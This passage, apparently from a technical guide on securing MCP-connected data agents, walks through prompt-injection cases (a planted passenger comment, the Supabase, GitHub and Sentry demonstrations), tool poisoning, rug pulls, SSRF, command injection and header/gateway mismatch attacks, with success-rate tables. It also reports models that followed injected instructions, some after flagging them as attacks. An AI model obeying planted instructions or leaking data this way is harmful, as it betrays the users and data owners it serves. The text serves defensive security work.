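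In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. This differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce something its developer prohibits. Willison thinks that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection because they see a jailbreak as an embarrassment for the model vendor. The outcome of a prompt injection also varies between runs, so planted text that fails once may succeed later.

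### From a passenger's comment to a tool call

Suppose the table of taxi trips has a column for passengers' comments, and the lakehouse also stores drivers' bank details. A passenger submits a comment that reads like advice on fixing a pipeline error. The advice includes looking up the bank details and posting them in a public channel. The comment also contains a malformed value, which makes the cleaning step crash and print the whole row. In the morning, an engineer asks the agent why the pipeline failed.

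| Step | Who or what does it | Authority used |
|---|---|---|
| Write the comment | The passenger | None on the lakehouse |
| Copy it into the trips table | The import job | The job's service account |
| Print it in the log | The failed pipeline | The pipeline's permissions |
| Return the log to the model | `get_job_logs` | The agent's credential |
| Read the bank details | `run_query` | The agent's credential |
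| Post them | A messaging tool | The engineer's messaging account |

Each step uses valid authority. The passenger has no account on the lakehouse, so the lakehouse never checks the passenger's permissions. Its records show only that the agent queried a table. To explain that query, an investigator would have to trace it back to a comment the passenger may have written weeks earlier.

The narrow role described earlier would block the query for bank details. But the passenger could still suggest a harmful change that the agent has permission to make, such as a "fix" that silently drops some trips.

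*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites a published vulnerability in an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system for running programs in containers. The server returned a container's log, and text in that log could influence a later tool call.

They also built a program that traces data through the code of MCP servers, both from a caller's arguments to sensitive operations and from outside sources to the results a tool returns. They applied it to 15,452 server repositories and confirmed 118 unsafe paths in 87 of them. Injected text can also reach a model through other servers, because any tool that returns a stranger's text unchanged can deliver an instruction, even if its code has no bugs.

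### Why types do not prevent it

A sentence telling the agent to query another table is a valid log line, so the server could check every result against its schema and still deliver the passenger's comment intact. How much room an attacker has depends on how many different values a field allows:

| Returned value | Declared form | Room for an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Log line | Any string | As much as the attacker wants |
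| Column name | Short string | A phrase or sentence |
| Branch handle | `br_` and six letters or digits | Almost none |
| Job status | One of three fixed values | None |
| Row count | Integer | None |

An attacker can still influence numbers and fixed values. For example, submitting a million false trips changes the row count, which may lead the agent to the wrong diagnosis. But a row count cannot contain an instruction to open the table of bank details.

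Limiting the length of a string offers only partial protection, because 100 characters are enough for a clear instruction. A strict pattern helps more where the value has a known form, such as a date. One server that Hou and colleagues analyse fetches web pages and checks that its argument is a well-formed web address. This check does not restrict the content of the page, which the tool returns to the model as text.

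A platform team can reduce the agent's exposure by returning numbers instead of text where numbers are enough. The counting query and the error-counting script described earlier save tokens and also keep most of the text from the model. But the script prints five lines from the logs, and a passenger who submits the same comment often enough may get it among them. It would be safer for the script to print only a count for each error type on a fixed list.

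But that would rarely be enough to fix the problem. An agent that sees only "ValueError: 14" cannot tell that NumPy and pandas are incompatible, so it has to read the error message.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, points out that injected text could also reveal a handle to an attacker or plant one of the attacker's own. For example, a log line might name a branch the attacker prepared and suggest merging it. A strict pattern would accept the planted handle because it has the right form, so only the server's own authorization check can stop the merge.

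### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and calls the combination the lethal trifecta:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker can influence.
- It has some way to send data out.

A team can use these conditions to judge a set of tools before anyone has found a specific attack. The seven lakehouse methods clearly meet two of them, since `run_query` reads private tables and `get_job_logs` returns text from outsiders. Whether the agent can also send data out depends on details that are easy to miss. If pipeline code can reach the internet, which Bauplan prevents, the agent can send data by editing a pipeline and calling `run_pipeline`. If a public website displays table B, the agent can publish private data by writing it to B and calling `merge_branch`.

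The host application may also leak data. Some chat windows load any image whose web address the model writes. If the model writes an address on the attacker's server and includes data in it, the attacker receives that data as soon as the window requests the image. Willison also counts links as a way to leak data, because a user may click one that contains stolen data.

Two servers can each be safe and still be dangerous together:

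| Tools connected to the host | Private data | Untrusted text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakehouse, read tools only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Web page fetcher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the agent has only the lakehouse's read tools, the passenger's comment might make it look up the bank details, but it could show them only to the engineer (assuming the chat window does not load images or show links). If it has only the page fetcher, a hostile web page could make it contact the attacker's server, but it would have nothing private to send. If it has both, the comment can lead it to query the bank details and then send them to the attacker's server as part of a web address it requests.

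Neither server's developer has made a mistake, and neither can detect the attack, because their servers don't receive each other's output. A team therefore has to reassess the whole set of tools whenever it adds a server, even one that seems harmless.

Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in products such as Slack, Microsoft Copilot and Google Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left. When users combine tools from several vendors, no single vendor can make such a fix.

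The three conditions apply only to data theft. To delete tables or corrupt a report, an attacker needs the agent to read untrusted text and have write permission, but the agent does not need access to private data or a way to send it out.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed that a single MCP server could meet all three conditions. As Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, recounts, the scenario was a customer support system with its data in a Supabase database. The database used row-level security, a feature of Postgres that decides for each row whether a role may read or change it. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the permissions of the three parties:

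| Who | Database role | What the role allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the attacker) | `anon` | Creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support worker | `support` | Reading and answering tickets, but not reading sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Running any SQL on any table |

A developer asked Cursor's built-in agent to list the latest support tickets. A customer's ticket contained instructions for the agent to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent did both with ordinary SQL, and the customer could then read the tokens in the support conversation.

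The attacker's role was set up correctly and could not reach the tokens. The support worker's role could not reach them either, so a worker who believed the attacker's message could not have followed its instructions. The attack worked because the agent read customers' messages while using a role exempt from row-level security.

In September, Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that its row-level security remained fully enforced. It acknowledged that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as in this demonstration. The row-level security claim is technically correct but not very reassuring, because the role the agent used is exempt from those rules by design.

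Supabase had wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the warning on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It also tried using a language model to detect dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures lowered the risk but did not eliminate it. It now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, and to use development databases, branches or anonymised data instead. It also advises them to turn off unneeded tool groups and keep manual approval on, although it expects users to tire of approving calls. Developers should also check that no part of a call is hidden off the screen.

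This advice does not fit pipeline repair well, because the fault may occur only with production data. On the example lakehouse, a branch contains the same rows as production, including passengers' comments and drivers' bank details. The branch protects the production tables from bad changes but still exposes private data to the agent.

Willison notes that read-only mode removes one condition for the attack, because the agent can no longer write the tokens into a ticket, but Supabase says that prompt injection is still the main concern in this mode. The setting stops data from leaking through the database but doesn't restrict a web fetcher or messaging tool in the same host. Willison also urged Supabase to warn users about these attacks much more clearly in its documentation.

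### The GitHub demonstration

A few weeks before Willison's post about Supabase, the security company Invariant Labs found the same weakness in GitHub's official MCP server. Its report, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes a test account with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private repositories with personal projects. The user had connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could also read the private repositories because the server acted through the user's account.

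Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for the agent and then, as the user, asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, gathered information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository. The pull request, which anyone could read, revealed the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

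By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. A careful user could have stopped the attack by refusing when the agent, which was supposed to read public issues, tried to open a private repository. But the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, because the server had done only what the user's account allowed. It recommended giving agents access to fewer repositories, monitoring them continuously, and limiting each session to one repository. The company sold software for enforcing such rules, but the one-repository limit would have blocked this attack, because the agent could not have opened a private repository in the same session after reading the public issues.

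In August 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that its remote MCP server would scan the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other secrets. The server blocks a call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to proceed. GitHub presented this as protection against prompt injection but said that it does not stop leaks of other data. The scan would not have caught the salary or the travel plans in the demonstration. It would be more useful against an attack like the one on Supabase, which stole access tokens, if it recognised the tokens' format.

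### Planted error reports in 2026

The best documented case of 2026, which closely resembles a pipeline repair, involves the error-tracking service Sentry. Its MCP server lets an agent read error reports from customers' software. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) shows how an outsider can add instructions to those reports.

A website that uses Sentry includes a key called a DSN in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. The key can only submit errors, not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. An attacker can copy the key and submit a false error that includes what looks like Sentry's own advice to fix the problem by running a software package, which the attacker controls. When a developer asks a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix the error, the Sentry server returns the false report and the agent runs the package.

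The package runs on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. Tenet Security says that an attacker could therefore access cloud keys, GitHub tokens, Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories. Sentry's server only returned data, and the agent ran the package through its own command-line access. A read-only server can therefore become dangerous when the same agent has a more powerful tool.

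Tenet Security found 2,388 exposed organisations. In controlled tests, more than 100 agents, some of them at very large companies, acted on planted errors. These figures do not give a success rate, because they leave out the agents that read a planted error and ignored it. Tenet Security also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells protection for agents. Still, results from more than 100 agents are much stronger evidence than a demonstration on a single test account.

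The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the attacker's code even when their instructions told them to ignore such content. Tenet Security reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged it and added a filter for one string, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. Such a filter blocks the published example, but an attacker can word the same instruction in many other ways.

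Researchers found related problems in other data products in 2026. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* reports that planted text could make Snowflake's coding agent run code that used the victim's login to steal and delete tables. About half the attempts succeeded, and Snowflake released a fix on 28 February. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes how an attacker could share a BigQuery AI assistant with hidden instructions to ignore the user's question and query the victim's tables.

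CyberScoop's *'GrafanaGhost' bypasses Grafana's AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports that researchers at Noma Security used the AI assistant in Grafana, a tool for viewing logs and metrics, to send out company data through an image. Grafana fixed its image display but disputed how serious the flaw was. According to daily.dev's *Grafana patches AI bug that could have leaked user data*, Grafana said that the attack required considerable user interaction and that the assistant warned the user. Noma said the attack took fewer than two steps and gave no visible sign.

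These were all demonstrations by researchers, but criminals use the technique too. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) states that Google and the security company Forcepoint reported attacks on production systems in spring 2026.

### How often attacks succeed against 2026 models

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, which describe a model's tested abilities and risks. The rates depend heavily on the agent's task and the number of attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from its February 2026 system card, and Digital Applied (2026) took coding figures for later Claude models from the June card. The table's results from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several developers, appear in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

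| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
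| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. In September, Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on the external benchmark for prompt injection through content.

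OpenAI tested how often prompt injections succeed against its three GPT-5.6 models, and reports the results as averages over individual queries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna when the instructions were in content that the agent processed, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. When the attacker wrote directly to Sol in the chat, only about 0.05% of attacks succeeded, so Sol was about 75 times as likely to fail when the attack arrived in processed content.

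OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, resisted 99.79% of attacks delivered through content, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models resist nearly every attack in them.

The two companies' figures are not comparable, since 2.0% is the rate within 15 attempts and 0.21% is the rate for an average query. Results from a single company can also mislead. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding, while the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, probably because the attacks were stronger rather than because the model was weaker. This suggests that a score of zero depends as much on the attacker as on the model.

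A team choosing a model for pipeline repair should also consider how closely a test resembles its own agent's work. A request to send an email is plainly out of place on a web page that a shopping agent is reading, but advice on resolving an error fits naturally in the error report that a repair agent reads. Malicious advice there may therefore be harder for the model to recognise as an attack.

### Are better models solving the problem?

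Those who think so can point to rapid progress. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three types of attack against five leading models, with 30 attempts for each type. About 66% succeeded on average, and attacks through malicious outside resources exceeded 81% in several scenarios. The attacker also controlled an MCP server in those tests, so the figures are not a strict baseline for planted data. Still, a fall from 3.77% to 0.21% between two successive OpenAI models suggests that training has a large effect.

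Attackers also face obstacles outside the laboratory. The passenger has to get a comment into a log that an agent will read, usually cannot see how the agent responded, and may alert the company with each failed attempt. If most attackers give up after a few tries, most would fail at a success rate well below 1% per attempt.

Willison rejects judging a defence by the percentage of attacks it stops. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison says that is a failing grade in web security. When a programmer properly separates SQL commands from input, no wording of the input can break the separation. A model that resists 99.79% of attacks in a test still follows some, and an attacker can search for wording that works.

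That search can take little effort. Anyone can practise on the same commercial model in private and use only the texts that succeeded. Repeated attempts against the real target may also be easy, since a passenger can submit many comments and Sentry accepts errors from anyone who copies a key. At a success rate of 0.21%, about one attack in 480 succeeds, and the results for Opus 4.6 as a screen-using agent show how much the number of attempts can matter.

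OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red's attacks in its internal tests. A person who tries a different kind of attack might therefore succeed more often than the published rate suggests. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on who can write to the agent's sources and how much harm one success could do. It may be acceptable for an agent that answers questions about public taxi statistics. The risk is greater for an agent that can read bank details and send messages, because nobody can take back a leaked table and a persistent attacker needs to succeed only once. A better model makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but an agent with no way to send data out cannot leak the table even when the model follows the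 planted instruction. For pipeline repair, the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of Willison's three conditions to remove, since the agent has to read logs and private tables but seldom needs to contact anyone outside the company.

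## Attacks through tool definitions and server software

Even if the platform's data contains nothing malicious, an attacker can still use an MCP server's tool definitions, which the model reads, or the code that runs when the model calls a tool. The server's developer may be the attacker, or may have made an ordinary programming mistake that an attacker can exploit through the agent.

### Instructions inside a tool's definition

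In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description or schema. Invariant Labs disclosed the attack in April 2025, using Claude Desktop and Cursor.

Suppose the engineer connects the repair agent's host to a second server, which draws charts. The description of its `draw_chart` tool contains instructions for drawing a chart, followed by a claim that compliance rules require a copy of certain tables with every chart. This poisoned description is in the model's context from the start of every task, whereas the passenger's comment in the taxi example reaches the model only if a log contains it.

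An attacker can also use an argument's description in the schema, because the model reads it when deciding what to supply. If `draw_chart` has an argument for "background data", the model may fill it with rows from a private table. The call then sends those rows to the attacker, who runs the server. A malicious server therefore supplies both the untrusted text and the way to send data out, so the attack needs the lakehouse only for the private data.

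A description can also change how the model uses another server's tools. The chart server cannot see the lakehouse's results, but its description could include a false rule about when to call `merge_branch`. The server could also offer its own tool called `run_query`, so that the host or the model might confuse it with the lakehouse's tool of the same name.

### Poisoned tools that the agent never calls

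In the first demonstrations, researchers wrote the hidden instructions by hand, and many attacks worked only if the agent called the poisoned tool. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing and studies attacks in which the agent never calls that tool. In its example, a user asks to read a file, and a poisoned description leads the agent to use a legitimate server's `write_file` tool to overwrite a security key.

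Their program starts from a copy or paraphrase of a legitimate tool's description, so that the poisoned tool looks relevant to the same requests. One language model writes five versions of the hidden instruction, a second checks whether each version looks malicious, and a third tests whether it redirects an agent. The program keeps the best version and repeats the process for up to three rounds. The table gives success rates on test cases built from 45 real MCP servers.

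| Model | Handwritten attack | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |

In the best case for the attacker, detectors flagged only 0.3% of the poisoned tools. Reasoning made the Qwen models more vulnerable, perhaps because a model that reasons longer about its tools attends more to their descriptions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

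The method of attack matters more than the rates, because a host that monitors only for calls to a suspicious tool will miss a harmful call made to a tool it trusts. It is safer to keep third-party servers out of any session that has powerful tools. For example, the repair agent doesn't need a chart server while it can merge into production.

### The November 2026 study of agent frameworks

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the agent's loop and passes tool definitions to the model. A framework could inspect those definitions before passing them on. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested whether any frameworks do this. They used 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (11 frameworks and, for comparison, OpenAI's plain API), for a total of 9,720 combinations.

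In each run, the agent received a harmless request and connected to two servers. The legitimate server had three tools for files and two for web requests, and the malicious one had poisoned tools. A shared folder held a planted secret, and a web server run by the researchers played the attacker's machine and recorded every request it received. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a result, or 22.9%. The successes differ in how far the attack got:

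| Outcome | Runs | Share of 9,215 |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's machine | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request reached it, without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but no request arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |

The last row includes many attacks that could have done real damage. In 1,067 of the runs in that row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. The test server only recorded these calls, but a real attacker would have received whatever they contained.

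The choice of framework made little difference overall:

| Framework | Attack success |
|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% |
| Eight other frameworks and the plain API | 23.4% to 26.1% |
| smolagents | 34.4% |

The plain API, with no framework, scored 25.3%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that none checked tool descriptions for instructions, so the two low scores have other causes. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required, although the models requested them.

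Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 runs before anything reached the model. Without those runs, its rate would be 25.0%, about the same as the other frameworks. Rejecting duplicate names is still an easy defence to add. The study may understate how many frameworks have a similar check, because for five of them the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition when two names matched.

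The high score for smolagents matters for pipeline repair because Tagliabue and Greco's repair agent uses that framework. Smolagents presents tools to the model as Python objects with documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli think this bypasses training that models received on ordinary tool definitions, but they did not test that explanation separately. The high score is still stronger evidence than Rai's six-task pilot, which found no extra risk from injected tool results for agents that write code.

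The choice of model mattered far more:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed twice as often as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those runs it identified the text as a prompt injection and then followed it, so a warning in an agent's output does not mean that the agent refused.

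The scenarios came from published techniques and were the same for every model, so similar attacks may have appeared in some models' training data. An attacker who adapts the wording to one model would probably succeed more often. Results also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 3.6% here and 66.7% against the automated attacks of Li and colleagues.

### Definitions that change after approval

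A server can offer a harmless tool definition until the user approves it and then replace it with a poisoned one. Security researchers call this a rug pull. None of the tested frameworks compares a tool's new description with the old one.

MCP lets a server notify clients that its tool list has changed, but a malicious server can skip the notification, so the host has to check for changes itself. It can do this by pinning tool definitions. When somebody approves a tool, the host should store a hash (a short fingerprint) of its complete definition, including the argument descriptions and annotations. Each time the host fetches the list, it should compare the hashes and withhold any new or changed tool until somebody reviews it.

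Pinning works only if someone reads the definition before approving it. The reviewer should question any mention of another server's tools, any web address and any argument that would collect more data than the tool needs. Software can help the reviewer but not replace them, since a scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built caught only 20 of their 45 scenarios. Pinning also creates work when definitions change for good reasons. On a platform such as Snowflake, where descriptions come from colleagues' comments, an edited comment would trigger a review.

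The code behind a pinned definition can still change. The security company CloudSEK describes the package postmark-mcp, in which a backdoor was found in September 2025, as the first confirmed malicious MCP server in real use. If a server runs on the user's machine, the team can also pin the exact package version. It should run the server in a sandbox and read the full command that starts it, since a shared configuration file can contain a malicious command. A remote server's operator can change the code at any time, so the only protection is to limit what the server receives.

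Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for these checks. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's SDK replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". LangChain's developers said validation did not belong in their library. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. That is reasonable for a server that a company runs itself, but not for one that an engineer found in a public directory. Until the frameworks change, the team that builds the host has to add pinning.

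### Injection into commands and queries

A server built without malicious intent can still be dangerous if it has an ordinary bug of the kind web developers have dealt with for decades. MCP servers often wrap code that only trusted colleagues used to call, and text planted by an attacker can now influence the arguments passed to that code.

Of the 118 unsafe paths that Hou and colleagues confirmed in their May 2026 study, 111 led to code execution, five to database queries and two to outgoing requests. In 97 of the 118, the server built a command as a string and passed it to the operating system's shell. A shell gives some characters special meaning, so an argument that contains them can add a second command.

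One of these servers offers a text editor. If the caller asks to view a folder, the server inserts the folder's path into a shell command that lists the files. It checks only that the path is absolute, but an absolute path can still contain the shell's special characters, so a caller can use the tool to run any command on the machine. Starting the program directly and passing each argument separately prevents this, because no shell interprets the arguments.

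Another server retrieves public security reports from a website and runs the website's response as JavaScript to read it. Anyone who controls the response can therefore run code on the server, even if the agent's argument is harmless. The server should parse the response as data instead.

The 118 paths are a minimum, because the reviewers kept only those they were confident enough to report to the developers from the 549 groups of candidates the search program produced. Other tools would have missed many of the bugs. On 32 known MCP vulnerabilities, four existing code analysers each found between one and 11, while the researchers' program found 30.

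Query injection is a particular danger for data platforms. Akamai, a network and security company, found an SQL injection flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, an analytics database. It also found flaws in the servers for Alibaba's RDS and Apache Pinot, another analytics database. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. The problems across the three servers included missing authentication and data that anyone could read without logging in.

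In the taxi example, `run_query` accepts any SQL by design, so a caller has no need for SQL injection. But `get_table_schema` takes a table name, which a carelessly written wrapper might paste into an SQL statement. A caller could then add their own statement, making the narrow tool as powerful as `run_query`, and perhaps more so if its database account has broader permissions. For ordinary values, the server should use a parameterized query, which sends them to the database separately from the SQL. Most databases do not accept a table name as a parameter, so the server should look the name up in the platform's catalogue and reject it if it is not there.

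### Requests to internal addresses

Importing data is the most common computation in Bauplan's logs, so suppose the lakehouse adds a tool that loads a file from a web address into a table. The server fetches the address from inside the company's network, where it can reach machines that outsiders cannot. An attacker who steers the agent can therefore use server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making the server fetch an internal page, such as one from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine its own cloud credentials. The tool then loads the response into a table that the agent can read.

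In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five unrelated organisations had fixed SSRF in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the AI database maker Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, had found all five flaws.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases. A tool built with it sends requests to a configured service, and the agent supplies part of the path. The toolbox cleaned this input but did not control redirects, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*. A crafted path could make the service redirect the request to another address, which the toolbox followed without checking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, dates from 31 July, so the flaw was public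 well before the October report. The flaw has a severity score of 8.0.

A documentation search server at JPMorgan had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address. A team can avoid this mistake by sending every outgoing request through one shared function that checks the address.

Mohiuddin argues that the flaw is structural, because teams that share no code keep producing it. Mohiuddin's five cases support that, but they came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how common the flaw is. CloudSEK cites a scan in which 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers were vulnerable, while Hou and colleagues confirmed only two cases in a larger sample. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counted. The candidate groups that Hou's team rejected included 122 in which the caller's input did not control where the request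 went.

A schema does not block internal addresses, because they are well-formed web addresses. Checking the address once is not enough, because a permitted site can redirect to an internal one, and an attacker's domain name can point to a public machine during the check and an internal one a moment later. The server should permit only the sites it needs, connect to the exact machine it checked, and repeat the check for every redirect. The team can also send all outgoing requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations, which protects any tool whose developer forgot the check.

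A malicious server can use the same trick on a client. To find out how to log in, the client fetches web addresses that the server supplies, and one of them may be internal. GitLab's *CVE-2026-58196* (2026) describes such a flaw in ToolHive, a program that runs MCP servers in isolated containers. ToolHive fetched these addresses from outside the containers, so the isolation did not help. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients require encrypted connections and block private addresses. It also warns developers against writing their own address filters, because simple filters miss internal addresses written in unusual forms.

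### Missing ownership checks on handles

In state-handle hijacking, an attacker obtains or guesses another user's handle, such as `br_7f3k9q`, and passes it to a tool. The server then acts on that user's data because it doesn't check who owns the handle.

The remedy is to store each branch under both its owner and its handle. Model Context Protocol recommends taking the owner's identity from the verified access token, never from anything the client can write:

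```python
branch = branches.get((token.user_id, branch_id))
if branch is None:
    return error("No branch has this identifier.")
```

This also blocks a handle that an attacker plants in a log, provided the attacker's branch belongs to a different account. It does not help if users share an account. If every unattended repair runs as the same service account, that account owns all the repair branches, and text in one log could lead an agent to merge a branch from another repair. The server should then also tie each branch to the repair that created it.

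### What the July 2026 revision moved to implementers

The stateless version of MCP fixed some of the protocol's old weaknesses but left developers with new checks to write. In Akamai's June analysis of the draft, Meiri, who leads a group of the company's security researchers, concluded that developers are now entirely responsible for critical security boundaries. That is somewhat too strong, since the final specification makes several of the checks mandatory, but a server that skips them will still appear to work.

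| Before | Since July 2026 | What the implementer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A session identifier in a header | Handles in tool arguments | The caller owns the handle |
| One handshake for each connection | Client details in every request | Those details grant no permissions |
| The server could send the client requests at any time | The server can only ask for input in reply to a call | The client has not altered the returned state |
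| The tool's name only in the message body | The name in a header as well | The header and body match |

Removing sessions ended the theft of session identifiers, but handles are more exposed in one respect, because they are part of the conversation and session identifiers were never in the model's context. The identifiers of long-running tasks are exposed in the same way. A server also needs to limit how many tasks each user can start, because a client can now start resource-intensive work and then disconnect.

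The client metadata in each request is unverified. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that attackers could add entries to this metadata to gain privileges. The attack works only if a server trusts such an entry, for example one that names the caller as an administrator, so servers should determine permissions from the access token alone.

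The client also holds the `requestState` string while a user confirms a merge. If that string contains the branch name in plain form, a dishonest client could get approval for one branch and then substitute another. The server should add a cryptographic signature that covers the user, the branch and an expiry time, or store the details itself and send only a random reference.

A mismatch between header and body could defeat a gateway that decides by tool name. Suppose the gateway lets an agent list jobs but not merge, and receives this request (shortened here):

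```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: list_jobs

{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "merge_branch",
              "arguments": { "branch_id": "br_7f3k9q" } } }
```

If a request's header names `list_jobs` but its body requests a merge, a gateway that reads only the header lets it through, and a server that doesn't compare the two performs the merge. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject such a request with status code 400. Planted text cannot cause the mismatch on its own, because the client's software writes the headers. But an agent that has a shell and can read the access token could send a mismatched request itself.

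Servers on older protocol versions never compare the two, so the gateway needs its own check. Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway enforcing policy reject requests whose stated protocol version does not require the comparison. A client may also encode an unusual tool name in Base64, which writes any data as plain characters, so the gateway has to decode the name before comparing it with its rules.

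Servers can also request that clients copy chosen arguments into headers, for example to route a query to the right region. Every proxy and logging system that handles the request can read these headers, so a developer should never choose an argument that holds a password or personal data. A gateway must not treat the values as proof of anything, because a model may have generated them. For example, a customer number in a header does not show that the caller is allowed to see that customer's tables.

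## Checking each call outside the model

A rule only controls access if software outside the model enforces it. An agent that follows a planted instruction usually sends well-formed requests with a valid token, so checks on handles and headers let them through. A line in the prompt, such as "Never merge into production without approval," can't reliably prevent this, because the model receives it in the same stream of text as the logs. The model will usually comply, but if it doesn't, the prompt can't block the call.

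### Prompt rules and enforced rules

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured the difference with 200 tasks in which the agent was not allowed to use the most relevant tool. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay a $5,000 refund. Each model was shown between 71 and 182 tools and had to choose one. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

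| Model | No rule | Prompt lists the permitted tools and forbids the rest | Proxy removes the forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without a rule and in 22% with one.

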